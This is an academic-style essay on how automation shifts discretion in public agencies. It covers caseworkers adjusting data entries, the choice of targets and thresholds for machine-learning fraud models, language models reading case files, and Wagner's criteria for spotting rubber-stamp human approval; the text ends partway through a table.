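The four schemes leave little doubt that an agency can remove officials from most of its routine decisions and operate that way for years, across millions of cases. How this happened varied between the schemes. In student finance, the computers came first and the detailed law followed, which fits the idea that automation pushes an agency towards rigid rules. For traffic fines, the statute and the system came in together, because people were not paying.

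The cases also leave it unclear who gained the discretion that officials lost. For fines, it was largely the legislature. In child benefit and income tax, much of it lies in old code that nobody can fully explain. DUO's selection method had large effects, but the official letters do not record whether a programmer, an analyst or a manager chose the factors.

All four schemes met the conditions that Bovens and Zouridis thought favourable to automation, such as a huge caseload and a law in if/then form. Bovens and Zouridis themselves asked how representative their first two cases were. We cannot tell from four successes what happens when an agency lacks one of these conditions, or how many agencies tried to automate this way and gave up. The cases are also not fully independent, since they share a legal system and some registers. Most of the detailed research came from Zouridis's book of 2000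 and van Eck's study of 2018, and both researchers also helped to write the theory.

No account measures how often the officials of the 1960s treated students unfairly, so we cannot tell whether students as a group fared better or worse under the computer. The work of the later clerks is also poorly documented. Bovens and Zouridis write that CJIB's staff made no legal or professional assessment when they entered data and verified addresses, but their article describes the job without reporting any observation of clerks doing it.

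## The view that frontline discretion survives in data entry and workarounds

On a rival account of automation, officials can no longer choose an outcome directly but keep a good deal of power over the data that determine it. A researcher who reads only the statute, the software specification and the organisation chart will conclude that officials have no discretion left, because none of these documents records how a caseworker fills in a form.

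### Curtailment and enablement

Buffat gave the two sides of the dispute their usual names in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (2015), a review of what was then a small literature. According to the curtailment thesis, technology reduces or abolishes the discretion of frontline staff. Bovens and Zouridis's argument about grants and fines is a version of this thesis. According to the enablement thesis, technology gives staff and citizens additional resources for action. De Boer and Raaphorst explain in *Automation and discretion* (2021) that for officials these might be time or knowledge. Like Buffat, they complain that much of the earlier work was deterministic, in that researchers assumed discretion would shrink once an agency installed the technology.

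Both theses can be true of the same system. Software may show a housing officer an applicant's previous tenancies, so that he knows more about her than his predecessor did, but no longer let him move her up the list. Busch, Henriksen and Sæbø studied a Norwegian district court and a tax office in *Opportunities and challenges of digitized discretionary practices* (2018) because earlier research had found both effects without explaining why. Part of their explanation was that staff judged systems by their professional norms and welcomed those that promoted professionalism.

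Findings from recent fieldwork are also mixed. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that digital systems gave frontline officials more information for assessing people's situations, as the enablement thesis predicts, but that the officials only partly used the tools and preferred to deal with clients in the traditional way. Pelssers (2025) examined a case-management system in the Belgian courts that handle road traffic offences, the field in which the Dutch had removed officials from routine decisions. The system simplified the paperwork before and after hearings and shifted responsibilities among judges, prosecutors, clerks and technologists.

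### Concealed discretion

Jorna and Wagenaar argued in 2007, on the basis of two Dutch cases, that automation conceals frontline discretion rather than moving it elsewhere. Zouridis and colleagues, who disagree with them, summarise the argument carefully. Before automation, the officials who handled cases dealt in person with other parts of the agency. A legal adviser who doubted a decision could ask the official why he had made it, and a policymaker could hear from him how the last set of rules had worked. Jorna and Wagenaar called such contacts "participatory boundary practices", a term from the organisational theorist Chris Argyris. Computerisation replaces them with what Argyris called artefacts, such as work instructions, reports and management information systems.

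A manager learns about casework from reports based on what the caseworkers typed. If a caseworker has taken a generous view of an applicant's circumstances, that view appears in the report as a fact. The manager can see that an office decided 400 applications on time, but not that two of its caseworkers would have described the same applicant differently. Jorna and Wagenaar thought the loss of personal ties could eventually cause the organisation to disintegrate.

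If this view is right, an agency's managers and system designers could sincerely believe that frontline discretion had gone when it had not, so interviewing them would not settle the matter. Concealment also makes the view hard to prove, since the lack of a record is not evidence that anything is hidden. Statistics might offer indirect evidence. If caseworkers adjust their entries, an unusual number of recorded incomes should fall just below a benefit's limit, but claimants who cut their own hours to stay under the limit would produce the same pattern. In practice, researchers have to watch caseworkers at work or persuade them to describe what they do.

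### How an entry becomes a decision

A rule-based system always gives the same output for the same inputs. An official who cannot change the rule can therefore still choose the result if the facts support more than one entry and those entries lead to different results.

Suppose a benefit of €400 a month goes to anyone whose income for the month is €1,000 or less. A freelance photographer does a €300 job on 30 March, and the client pays her on 2 April. Her other income is €840 in March and €650 in April. The form has a field for "income for the month", and neither the law nor the guidance specifies whether this means money earned or money received.

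| How the caseworker enters the €300 | March income | April income | Benefit for the two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| In March, when she did the work | €1,140 | €650 | €400 |
| In April, when the client paid | €840 | €950 | €800 |
| Half in each month | €990 | €800 | €800 |

The software always pays the benefit when the income entered for a month is €1,000 or less, and the caseworker cannot change that. But she can justify entering either €840 or €1,140 for March, so her choice of month decides whether the photographer qualifies. If the photographer's other income in March had been only €400, every justifiable entry would have given the same result, and the caseworker would have had no discretion. Such discretion therefore arises mainly near a cut-off, or where a fact can be described in more than one way, such as whether two people who share a flat are a couple.

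Researchers often call this manipulation, but the word covers different kinds of conduct. Entering the €300 in April is a reasonable reading of an unclear rule, while entering it as €100 would be false. A caseworker might also try March first, see a refusal on the screen and then change the month to April. That entry is defensible, but she chose it for its result.

Discretion in data entry complicates the idea of quasi-automation. An official who settles difficult cases by deciding what to type may then accept every output and appear only to approve the system's results. Counting how often officials override the system would miss those earlier decisions, and the count could be the same for an official who copied every figure from a payslip without thinking about it.

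### What caseworkers and inspectors do

The most direct evidence comes from *Displacement as Regulation* (Raso 2017), a qualitative study of how caseworkers at Ontario Works, the Canadian province's social assistance programme, made decisions with new case-management software. Caseworkers risked being reduced to data entry clerks. They responded by becoming expert at translating a client's circumstances into entries that produced a decision closer to their own view of her needs and of welfare law. These ways to "manipulate the system" were common knowledge among caseworkers but invisible to managers, auditors and benefit recipients.

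This is very close to what Jorna and Wagenaar described in a different country and programme. It shows that caseworkers adjusted entries, but not how often they did so or how much money depended on the adjustments.

Ontario Works was also a highly rule-bound programme. *The Space in the Rules*, a study of its case managers' views on discretion, focuses on how they dealt with complex and contradictory policy directives. When two directives conflict, the caseworker still has to choose between them, however detailed each one is. Weak checking leaves caseworkers more room for discretion. In 2018 the Auditor General of Ontario found that staff had frequently not completed the required checks of applicants' income and assets, though a missing check does not prove that anyone adjusted the figures.

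Raso cites two Canadian studies of risk-assessment forms, which convert staff's answers about an offender into a score. Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull wrote in 2009 about "negotiated risk" in probation. Ballucci's 2012 case study examined the subversion and negotiation of one such form, the Level of Service Inventory, at a youth custody facility. These forms can leave staff more latitude than an income form does, because some questions ask for an opinion. If a young man has 19 points and 20 would put him in a higher-risk category, an officer's answer to a final question about whether his friends are a bad influence determines his category, but the file shows only the total.

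Zouridis and colleagues cite 2004 research by Koopmans-van Berlo and de Bruijn, which found that information technology reduced inspectors' freedom, but that inspectors behaved strategically to protect what was left. De Boer and Raaphorst mention a 2010 study of children's services by Wastell and colleagues, whose title refers to "Švejkism", after the fictional Czech soldier who frustrates his superiors while appearing to obey them.

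For a larger test, De Boer and Raaphorst surveyed inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority in autumn 2018, when it was introducing a system called INSPECT. Inspectors visited businesses such as restaurants and slaughterhouses and entered their observations. The system then generated a verdict on whether the business had complied, which could include a fine, and inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. Of the 1,153 inspectors who made site visits, 549 completed the questionnaire, and 82 of these used INSPECT.

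INSPECT users felt they had slightly less discretion than their colleagues. The correlation was only −0.11, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation between inspectors, and in the full statistical model the effect was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.069). Users were also somewhat stricter about rules and sanctions. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they paid more attention to the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors, although this result was also not significant at the 5 per cent level. Users and their colleagues did not differ significantly in how far they explained the rules to businesses or weighed mitigating circumstances. The feeling of having less discretion did not account for the differences in how they enforced the law.

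De Boer and Raaphorst draw inconsistent conclusions from this. In the abstract they report no empirical evidence for curtailment, but in the discussion they refer to "the empirical evidence for the curtailment thesis". Their measure is also weak. They asked inspectors whether working with the authority's intervention policy "feels like a harness in which I cannot easily move", which is more about the policy than the software. They surveyed everyone only once, so the INSPECT users may have differed from the rest before they got the system. The minister cancelled INSPECT in April 2019 because of its cost and poor management, so nobody could repeat the survey after inspectors had used the system for years.

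The survey did not cover how inspectors chose which observations to record, which is its main gap for the argument about data entry. An inspector could feel tightly constrained and still know that describing a kitchen floor as "worn" instead of "dirty" would spare the owner a fine.

### Helping a client by adjusting the entry

Officials supplied the facts that a rule required long before they had computers. The hospital doctors Lipsky describes got people treatment they needed this way, while the Boston housing staff's use of the same technique helped to keep housing projects segregated.

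The case for this discretion is that software may offer no way to make an exception for someone the rule fits badly. The photographer could not spend the €300 in March, because she did not have it yet. If a caseworker enters it for March, the photographer may be able to appeal, but she has to pay her rent in the meantime. A caseworker who knows the client and the law may be the only person who can prevent an unjust result in time.

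The strongest objection is that nobody else can examine the choice. The file shows an income of €950 in April and looks like any other, so a court reviewing the decision would find the rule correctly applied to the recorded facts. A claimant with a stricter caseworker would have no reason to complain, because she would not know that a colleague would have entered her income differently. In the 1960s a superior at least approved each Dutch student's grant. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) uses the term "process-oriented harms" for damage that algorithmic decision-making does to the fairness of the process itself. A hidden adjustment can also damage that fairness, even when the client deserves the money.

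This discretion is also unequal, because a client's chances depend on whether her caseworker knows the technique and thinks she deserves it. De Boer and Raaphorst cite several studies in which automation reduced unequal outcomes because the systems took less account of individual characteristics. In one, Wenger and Wilkins (2009) found that women claiming unemployment insurance did better when claims moved from face-to-face meetings to the telephone. Some of the discretion officials lost had evidently worked against those women.

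Whether a client gets an exception may even depend on things unrelated to that client. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can override only a limited number of recommendations, because places are scarce and supervisors notice overrides. She should use an override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving it for a later case. Suppose she has one override and two cases left. An override has an even chance of helping in the second case, and the average gain when it helps is 10 points. Saving the override is therefore worth 5 points on average, so she should use it on the first case only if the gain would be 5 points or more.

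Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers made more exceptions in favour of one type of housing when people had recently left it and freed places. Exceptions were most common on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Because they had to infer the normal rule from past placements, some apparent exceptions may only reflect factors the inferred rule left out, and staffing or intake schedules could explain the timing. Still, researchers can look for such exceptions in the records, whereas adjusted entries are much harder to find.

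False entries also damage the data. Another agency that reuses the caseworker's figure for the photographer's income will treat it as fact, and so will an analyst who searches the records for signs of fraud. If an auditor later rejects the entry, the photographer may have to repay the benefit even though she did not make the entry. Policymakers also hear fewer complaints about a bad rule when caseworkers quietly protect people from it, so the rule stays in force for everyone whose caseworker follows it strictly. A hardship clause, with a field for the caseworker's reasons, would give the same relief openly. Hidden adjustments are therefore hardest to condemn where the designers provided no such field.

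### When the data come from another agency

Zouridis and colleagues accept much of this view, at least where the law is complex. In their history of screen-level agencies, once the computer began to propose decisions, officials were left with manipulating information to get the outcome they wanted. But they think discretion in individual cases will probably disappear in the longer run, faster in some places than in others. One reason is that officials enter less and less of the data, as citizens fill in forms online and agencies reuse one another's records.

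If the photographer were an employee claiming Universal Credit, no caseworker would choose the month, because the figure would come from her employer's report. She would still have an interview with a caseworker and could send messages through an online journal, as Raso and Adelmant explain in *Bureaucracy* (2024). But a sympathetic official could not have helped the four mothers who went to court over their paydays, as one might have helped an Ontario claimant. Norway goes further with child benefit, using software and government databases to pay it without a caseworker or an application.

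Raso and Adelmant argue that this moves the work of describing a case to other people rather than abolishing it. Claimants do some of it, choosing among preset options that may not match their experience. Employers do more, and a mistake in the wages they report can lead to the suspension of someone's benefit. But neither group has discretion in the sense that officials did. A payroll clerk who dates a wage the 29th instead of the 30th is not considering anyone's benefit. The shift therefore supports the prediction that officials will lose control of the inputs, but casts doubt on the idea that system designers gain all of it.

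The prediction is most convincing for facts already held in a register, such as wages and births. It is weaker where the input is a judgement, as when an inspector assesses the condition of a kitchen or a probation officer assesses a young man's friends. Registers can also be wrong. Raso and Adelmant point out that when the data suggest someone owes money or has broken a condition, she has to prove otherwise, often without knowing why the system flagged her. An official may then have to decide whether to believe her. The Dutch student finance agency had access to municipal address records but still sent inspectors to students' rooms to judge who really lived there.

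## The view that learning systems exercise a discretion of their own

When programmers turn a statute into software, somebody chooses each branch of the decision tree, including how many years without contact prove that a student's parents are unwilling to pay. Machine learning derives patterns from past cases instead of relying on someone to choose each rule. A trained model may give a high fraud score to a claimant who recently changed her bank account, rents a room and applied late in the month, although nobody at the agency thought of that combination.

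Learning systems fit poorly with the 2002 thesis that discretion lies with the people who write the rules. Zouridis and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they had not dealt with artificial intelligence, and predicted that computers would in turn replace the software engineers and data analysts. Other scholars have begun to describe the system itself as exercising discretion, or something close to it.

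### Artificial and digital discretion

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) introduce the term "artificial discretion" for the use of AI to augment or automate administrative discretion. They assess it task by task, comparing the AI with an unaided official doing the same task.

In their view, the right use of AI depends on how much discretion a task needs, which depends on how specific the task is and how complex its environment is. Issuing parking tickets needs little discretion, so an agency can automate it. A police officer intervening in a domestic dispute has procedures to follow but can respond in many ways, and designing a new programme is almost entirely open-ended. For less structured tasks, where data are scarce or success is hard to define, they would use AI to support a person's decision. They also see a case for automation where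 some officials decide much better than others.

They expect AI to improve decisions mostly by avoiding the faults of human decision-makers. Officials make poor predictions about which children should go into foster care. They decide differently when tired or upset, and some are prejudiced or steer contracts to political allies. AI also costs very little per additional case, so an agency could take on work it could never have afforded to pay staff to do.

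However, Young and colleagues warn that AI could increase inequality and make decisions less transparent. Officials would lose contact with tasks they now learn from. AI is also so easy to scale up that it tempts managers into designs that are too ambitious and complicated. They admit that nobody knows how much discretion a task must involve before people do it better than AI.

That gap matters because ordinary if/then software already handles many of the simplest tasks. Foster care is one of their examples of a decision that AI might improve, but it needs a great deal of discretion, which is where their framework gives the least guidance. They also treat AI as more efficient than people at any separate task it can complete, which leaves out the cost of managing it. When Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting benefit fraud, it let go about a third of the unemployment agency staff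 who dealt directly with citizens. The state later had to create new jobs to oversee the system and its data, according to *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022).

Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) applied the idea to health insurance auditing and policing. They found that the effect of AI on discretion does not rise or fall steadily from street-level to system-level agencies. They also thought AI might speed up the move towards system-level bureaucracy, even in organisations that had resisted it.

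"Digital discretion" is an older and much broader term. Busch and Henriksen (2018) use it for any computerised routine or analysis that influences or replaces officials' judgement, which would include the grants computer of the early 1980s. They reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017 and concluded that digital discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. *Digital Discretion*, a study of Swedish social assistance, applies the term to software robots, which it describes as only "weak" AI. *ICT and discretion*, a review of studies from January 2017 to October 2022, found that AI had become by far the most common technology in the field. A finding about digital discretion may therefore concern a simple form-filling program or a trained model, and a finding about one cannot safely be applied to the other.

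### What designers still choose

The people who build a fraud model decide what it learns from, though they do not write the pattern it finds. If inspectors checked one district more often than the others, they will have found more fraud there, and a model trained on their results will give the district's residents higher scores.

The designers must also choose a recorded result, called the target, to stand for fraud. If they use "the agency demanded repayment", the model will pick out people who misread the form as well as people who lied. American bail systems show how much can depend on this choice. In *Street–Level Algorithms* (2019), Alkhatib and Bernstein explain that some designers use records of whether released defendants came back to court, and that many models learn from judges' earlier decisions. A model trained on those decisions predicts what a judge would have done, including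 the effect of the judge's prejudices, rather than what the defendant will do.

Then the designers select the features, the facts about each person that the model may use. Leaving out a sensitive fact does not guarantee fair treatment, because other facts can stand in for it. For example, the Dutch student finance agency's risk score put students with a migration background at a disadvantage, even though it did not use that background as a criterion.

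Finally, somebody has to set a threshold. A fraud model typically scores each claim, and the agency investigates those that score above the threshold. Suppose a model scores 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims caught | 700 | 400 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 300 | 600 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 4,300 | 600 |
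| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 40% |

Both columns use the same model. With the lower threshold, the agency catches 300 more fraudulent claims and investigates 3,700 more honest people, about 12 for each extra fraud caught.

Comparing the accuracy of the two thresholds does not show which is better. The lower one classifies 95.4 per cent of claims correctly and the higher one 98.8 per cent, but a model that flagged no claims would classify 99 per cent correctly.

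Comparing the thresholds in money still leaves a policy choice. Suppose each fraud caught saves the agency €2,000 and each investigation costs it €100. The lower threshold then brings in €900,000 after costs and the higher one €700,000, so an agency that looked only at its own budget would choose the lower. But if an investigation costs an honest claimant more than about €54 on average, in lost time or a late rent payment, the extra €200,000 no longer covers the harm. Whether to count that harm, and what value to put on it, is a policy question that training data can't answer. In practice an analyst might set the threshold so that inspectors get as many flags as they can handle. The size of the inspection team would then determine how many honest people come under suspicion, perhaps without anyone noticing that this was a policy choice.

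The consequences of a flag matter as well. A letter asking for a payslip does much less damage than a suspended benefit. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, compares six American welfare systems and concludes that the decisive design feature is who bears the consequences of a system's errors. Los Angeles County deliberately made the state bear them in its homelessness prevention system. Michigan's MiDAS made claimants bear them, and falsely accused tens of thousands of people. A single administrative decision switched MiDAS on, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. The contrast is a little too neat, because a false positive was always likely to do less harm in Los Angeles, which was looking for people to help, than in Michigan, which was looking for people to accuse.

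The thesis that discretion passes to designers is therefore partly right. Designers, or the managers who instruct them, still choose roughly how many honest claimants the agency will investigate, but not which ones.

### Officials, algorithms and unfamiliar cases

Alkhatib and Bernstein, two computer scientists at Stanford, compare systems that make decisions about people to Lipsky's officials and call them "street-level algorithms". They think the comparison exposes a serious weakness in these systems. When an official meets a case that the rules did not foresee, she can consider what the rule is for and revise her understanding of it before she decides. A trained model classifies the new case by applying the boundary between outcomes that it has already learned, sometimes with high confidence. Its developers can move that boundary only after the decision, often because somebody has complained.

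Their clearest example is Facebook's ban on nudity. In 2008 mothers protested because the company had removed pictures of them breastfeeding, and it changed the policy to allow such pictures. The moderation team then met cases that the new policy did not cover, such as pictures in which the baby was not eating, or in which an adult or an animal was at the breast. The team debated whether these counted as breastfeeding, and why, before deciding where to draw the line. Facebook later used algorithms to detect nudity, and these removed several of the same kinds of picture because their training data led them to classify those pictures as nudity.

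YouTube had a similar problem with the software that decides which videos may carry advertising. Videos with words such as "transgender" in the title lost their advertising, but earned money normally once their makers removed the word. YouTube apologised and said its system sometimes made mistakes about context. But a model can make hundreds of thousands of decisions before anyone corrects it, and until then its mistake is effectively the policy.

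Alkhatib and Bernstein doubt that more training data would help much. Language and customs change, so past data will always miss something. Unusual combinations of circumstances are also so rare that ten times as much data might add only one more example. Sending cases to a person when the model's confidence is low helps, but models often give high confidence scores to cases unlike anything in their data. Alkhatib and Bernstein put more hope in appeals. An agency could show a claimant the past cases that the model treated as most similar to hers, so that she could explain why hers is different.

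The argument gives officials rather too much credit. The American court that spent a minute or less on most of its cases can't have rethought the rules much. The Dutch head of department who refused to believe that a student with a car could be poor did respond to something new, but badly. Still, his prejudice affected only the applicants who came before him, whereas a faulty model affects everyone it scores until its developers find the fault.

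### Language models that read the file

Alkhatib and Bernstein were writing in 2019, before large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, could read a whole case file and write a reasoned decision. In the case of the freelance photographer who did a €300 job in March and was paid in April, a conventional scoring model would have a field for her monthly income but no place for a letter explaining the delay. A language model can read the letter together with the regulation. It can point out that the regulation doesn't settle whether income counts when she earns it or when she receives it, explain both readings, and recommend one of them or refer the case to an official. It can do this before anyone decides her claim, even if no earlier case has raised the same point. Some algorithms can therefore now reconsider a rule before a decision is made, not only afterwards.

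The objection still has some force, though. A caseworker who settles on April will probably remember doing so when the next freelancer applies. A language model normally does not change while an agency uses it, so its interpretation of the regulation carries over only if the agency stores it and supplies it with the next file. Otherwise, two photographers with identical facts could get different answers because they worded their letters differently.

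An agency could prevent this by instructing the model to count income on the day of payment. But that instruction is a rule written in plain language instead of code, and whoever drafts it makes the choice for every freelancer. Language models might therefore return some discretion to legal policy staff, who could write such instructions without a programmer. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue that research should look beyond the discretion frontline staff feel they have, because AI changes discretion across the whole system of government. Their paper offers a conceptual framework and does not measure how well any model handles a case.

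The model's written reasons are harder to assess. A language model can write as fluent an argument for March as for April, so the text does not prove what led to the recommendation. An agency can partly check the reasons by editing the file. If the stated reason is the date of payment, changing that date should change the recommendation, and changing the photographer's name should not. Officials also rationalise, but a supervisor who doubts a caseworker's reasons can ask her about them and expect her to act on the same reasons next time.

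Software influenced the reasons officials gave for their decisions before language models arrived. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes a program that takes American disability examiners through a five-step legal test on a series of screens. The steps come from a regulation, but the program determines the order in which examiners consider the evidence and which options they see at each stage. It then generates a standard document that becomes the agency's official explanation, which judges rely on when they review the decision. If a language model wrote the explanation instead, it would probably read better and fit the case more closely. A judge might then find it even harder to tell whether the examiner had thought about the case at all.

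To test Alkhatib and Bernstein's objection properly, an agency would need to give unusual files separately to experienced officials and to a language model. Reviewers could then compare how often each flagged that the rule fitted badly. High agreement on ordinary files would be poor evidence either way, because the objection is about unusual ones.

### Whether "discretion" is the right word

The argument for the word "discretion" is that it draws attention to how a system treats people. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI in government is often better compared to a street-level bureaucrat than to a neutral instrument or a policymaker. She thinks it resembles an indifferent bureaucrat, and worries that an agency full of such systems would have too little variety in its moral outlook. In an ordinary office, a claimant who meets a strict caseworker may find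 a more sympathetic one next time, but that can't happen if the same model scores every claim.

McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm cannot exercise discretion. He is writing about Canadian public law, where discretion is a duty as well as a power. An official who has it must stay within the statute, avoid arbitrariness and bias, keep an open mind and form her own opinion on the facts of the case. An algorithm that follows fixed instructions never forms an opinion, and adding randomness only makes its results arbitrary. McCann would object even to a model with the same error rate for every group, because nobody would have exercised the discretion that the legislature intended.

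McCann does not object to automation where the law requires no judgment. Vancouver issues a dog licence to any owner who supplies the required information and pays, and a computer can do that well. But the city also imposes muzzle and security requirements on dogs with a known propensity to attack without provocation, and he thinks nobody can apply that description without discretion.

McCann's argument works better against a scoring model than against a language model. He suggests that the test in the cases on open-mindedness is whether making submissions to the decision-maker would be futile. Writing to a model that has no field for her letter would be futile for the photographer, but a language model's recommendation might change if the letter were included in its input. Even so, the language model would not provide what McCann calls human commitment, because the decision might be made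 without any person considering her circumstances and accepting responsibility for the result.

The main practical objection to the word "discretion" is that a model cannot be made to explain itself or be disciplined, as a caseworker who abuses her discretion can. People therefore have to answer for what the model does, and sometimes they cannot. *The Automated Administrative State* recounts a case in which officials of an American state agency admitted that they did not know how their own automated system worked. The software vendors and the algorithm's creators could not or would not explain it either, and a federal court ordered the agency to stop using it.

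Young and colleagues define "artificial discretion" as a way of using AI, and the term is reasonable in that sense, but it is misleading if it means that the model itself has discretion. People decided to use the model and chose its target and threshold. Those choices led to the pattern by which it selects some claimants and not others, although nobody chose the pattern itself. Calling this the model's discretion makes it too easy for an agency to treat the outcome as somebody else's decision.

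McCann thinks officials can keep their discretion if they use an algorithm only as a tool. He imagines an animal welfare society whose algorithm reads adoption forms and recommends that an employee approve the application, reject it or look further. The employee reads the answers that the algorithm has highlighted, looks over the rest of the form, finds no reason to disagree and follows the recommendation. In McCann's view, she has exercised discretion. He would be less sure if her employer required her to work faster than she could without the algorithm, because she might never form an opinion of her own.

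## The view that a human who only approves leaves the process automated

The employee in McCann's example reads the adoption form and could reject the algorithm's recommendation. Ben Wagner is concerned with workers who can do neither. In *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019), he defined quasi-automation as the inclusion of a human merely as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated system. Such a worker approves the machine's output without forming her own judgement of the case. Wagner argues that the process is still automated in substance and that the law should treat it as automated.

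### How adding a person can weaken protection

The argument starts from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It also gives that person special safeguards, though lawyers disagree about whether these include an explanation of the decision. These rules do not apply if a human takes part in the decision, on the assumption, Wagner writes, that the human will actually check the machine's result.

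Suppose a city's software refuses 500 housing grants a day. If the software sends out the refusals itself, the applicants can rely on the safeguards for automated decisions. The city then hires a clerk to sign off the refusals, but expects her to approve them all and gives her no time to read the files. The applicants get the same refusals and may lose the safeguards. The clerk may also have to answer for the mistakes, because she formally made the decisions. Nobody corrects the software, since nobody officially regards it as the decision-maker. Wagner concludes that adding a nominal human can harm people's rights instead of protecting them.

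The loophole may be smaller than this suggests, because European data protection authorities had already said that a token check would not count as human intervention. Wagner cites their guidance and builds on it.

Engineers have long divided work between people and machines using a list that Paul Fitts published in 1951 of what each does better. Fitts thought judgement was unique to people, and Wagner agrees that important decisions need it. He does not want fewer humans in these systems, but he argues that putting a person in the process doesn't guarantee that she will use her judgement.

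In April 2019 Wagner told Canadian members of parliament that people often rubber-stamp automated decisions after three to five seconds, and that the purpose is to evade legal rules, according to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2019). In the article he writes more cautiously that companies could use humans in this way. He infers this motive largely from how organisations arrange the work, and documents no company that hired approvers to escape a particular rule. Some approvers may be left over from an earlier procedure, as the Dutch grants officials were by the early 1980s, but the applicant loses the same protection whatever the reason.

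### Human or machine at fault

Wagner also criticises what he calls binary liability, the assumption that either the human or the machine must be at fault. He connects it with a social need to blame someone. If the city's clerk approves a refusal based on a wrong income figure, she and the software both contributed to the mistake. A court that asks only which of them decided will find her name on the decision and have no reason to examine the software or the workload her manager gave her.

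Wagner wants the law to consider the human and the technology together. He also thinks that blaming an individual and paying damages is not enough, and that the organisation should have to change the procedure that caused the harm. A machine cannot pay damages, so in practice the people who built, bought or managed the system would have to bear part of the responsibility. Wagner does not work out how to divide it among them.

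Wagner's model is aviation, where a 2014 European regulation on reporting and analysing incidents calls for a "just culture". Front-line staff should escape punishment for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. For example, a mechanic who misread a confusing gauge could report the mistake without fear, and the airline could then replace the gauge. Wagner adds that courts increasingly consider the organisation's liability as well as the individual's.

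A just culture sets out when an employer should excuse the operator, but not who should compensate an injured passenger. It also depends on good records. Aircraft must carry black boxes, but Wagner points out that cars had no such requirement when he wrote. A benefits agency would need a comparable record, such as a log of what the official saw on her screen and how long she had the file open.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

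Wagner's clearest case of responsibility without control is the partly self-driving car. The law typically requires a human driver, who must take over if the system fails. Citing earlier research, Wagner says the driver needs roughly 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control. At 70 miles an hour, the car travels about 310 metres in 10 seconds and around a kilometre in 30 to 40. The software's errors are also hard for the driver to predict, because software tends to misidentify objects, while human drivers tend to lose concentration. Wagner argues that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable for accidents.

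He also considers a proposal for an "ethical knob", which would let the driver set how much the car favours her interests over other people's. This would give her control that better matches her liability, but the liability would still be focused on her.

Wagner cites *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), a simulator experiment in which the car steered and controlled its own speed on a motorway. It handed control back either after six minutes or when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both conditions, the 37 drivers in the analysis took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, though they steered more steadily when they could predict the handover. The longer figure therefore measures how soon a driver can hold a steady course, not how soon she can brake for a pedestrian.

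Wagner also cites this study for the claim that disengagement of the automation is an impractical way to keep drivers in the loop, but he leaves out the word "regular". Merat and colleagues meant switching the system off at intervals to keep drivers alert.

Later research shows that take-over time varies a good deal with the circumstances. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found across 129 studies that drivers on average took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when using a handheld device. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that an alert shortens the time by 64.7 per cent. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, pointed out that some drivers may take much longer than the average, and that a quick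 take-over is not necessarily a good one. Designers therefore have some influence over whether the driver can do her job, which strengthens the case for holding them responsible along with her.

The comparison with an official is imperfect. The driver does not approve anything, because the car carries on unless she intervenes. Traffic also limits how long she has to react, and no manager can give her more time, whereas an official usually has too little time because her employer has given her too many cases.

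### Seven criteria

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The first is how much time a person has for the task, because someone with less time is more likely to be a rubber stamp. Computer logs could show how long she spends on each file, but an investigator would also need to know how long a careful reading takes, since three minutes may be plenty for a change of address but far too little for a disputed disability claim.

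The second criterion is whether she is qualified for the specific task. Job descriptions, training records and her ability to explain the rule behind a proposal would all be evidence. A course in operating the software is little evidence that she understands benefits law.

Third, the more legal liability the person bears if something goes wrong, the more Wagner suspects that she is there to absorb it. Contracts, court cases and disciplinary records could show who has been held responsible for past errors.

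The fourth criterion is psychological and social support, because some of this work demands intense concentration or involves disturbing material. Wagner treats such support as a sign that the organisation wants real decisions. Evidence of it might include access to counselling, rest breaks and staff turnover. The connection is indirect, because workers may approve everything despite good support or make real decisions despite exhaustion.

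Fifth, a system is more likely to be quasi-automated if its user has to adapt to it than if its designers built it around her needs. An investigator could check whether the user can record a fact that the screen has no field for, or get the screen changed when it causes mistakes.

Sixth, she must have access to all the information relevant to a correct decision. The best evidence would come from comparing what her screen showed with the complete file, especially in cases where an appeal later succeeded.

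The last criterion is agency, which for Wagner means that the official has authority to change the outcome and regularly does so. Written rules can establish that authority, and records of overrides can show whether she uses it, although an official with few overrides may agree with the system because it is usually right.

### One benefits office, seven answers

In a hypothetical office, software looks for claimants whose recorded income has risen above the limit and proposes to stop their benefit. An official approves or rejects each proposal. She handles 150 in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day.

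| Criterion | What happens in the office | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She has three minutes per case, but a file takes 12 to read | Quasi-automation |
| Qualification | She has had two days' training in the software and none in benefits law | Quasi-automation |
| Liability | Claimants can sue her personally over a wrongful decision | Quasi-automation |
| Support | An experienced colleague answers questions, and staff regularly rotate to other work | A real decision |
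| Adaptation | To reject a proposal, she must choose one of four fixed reasons | Quasi-automation |
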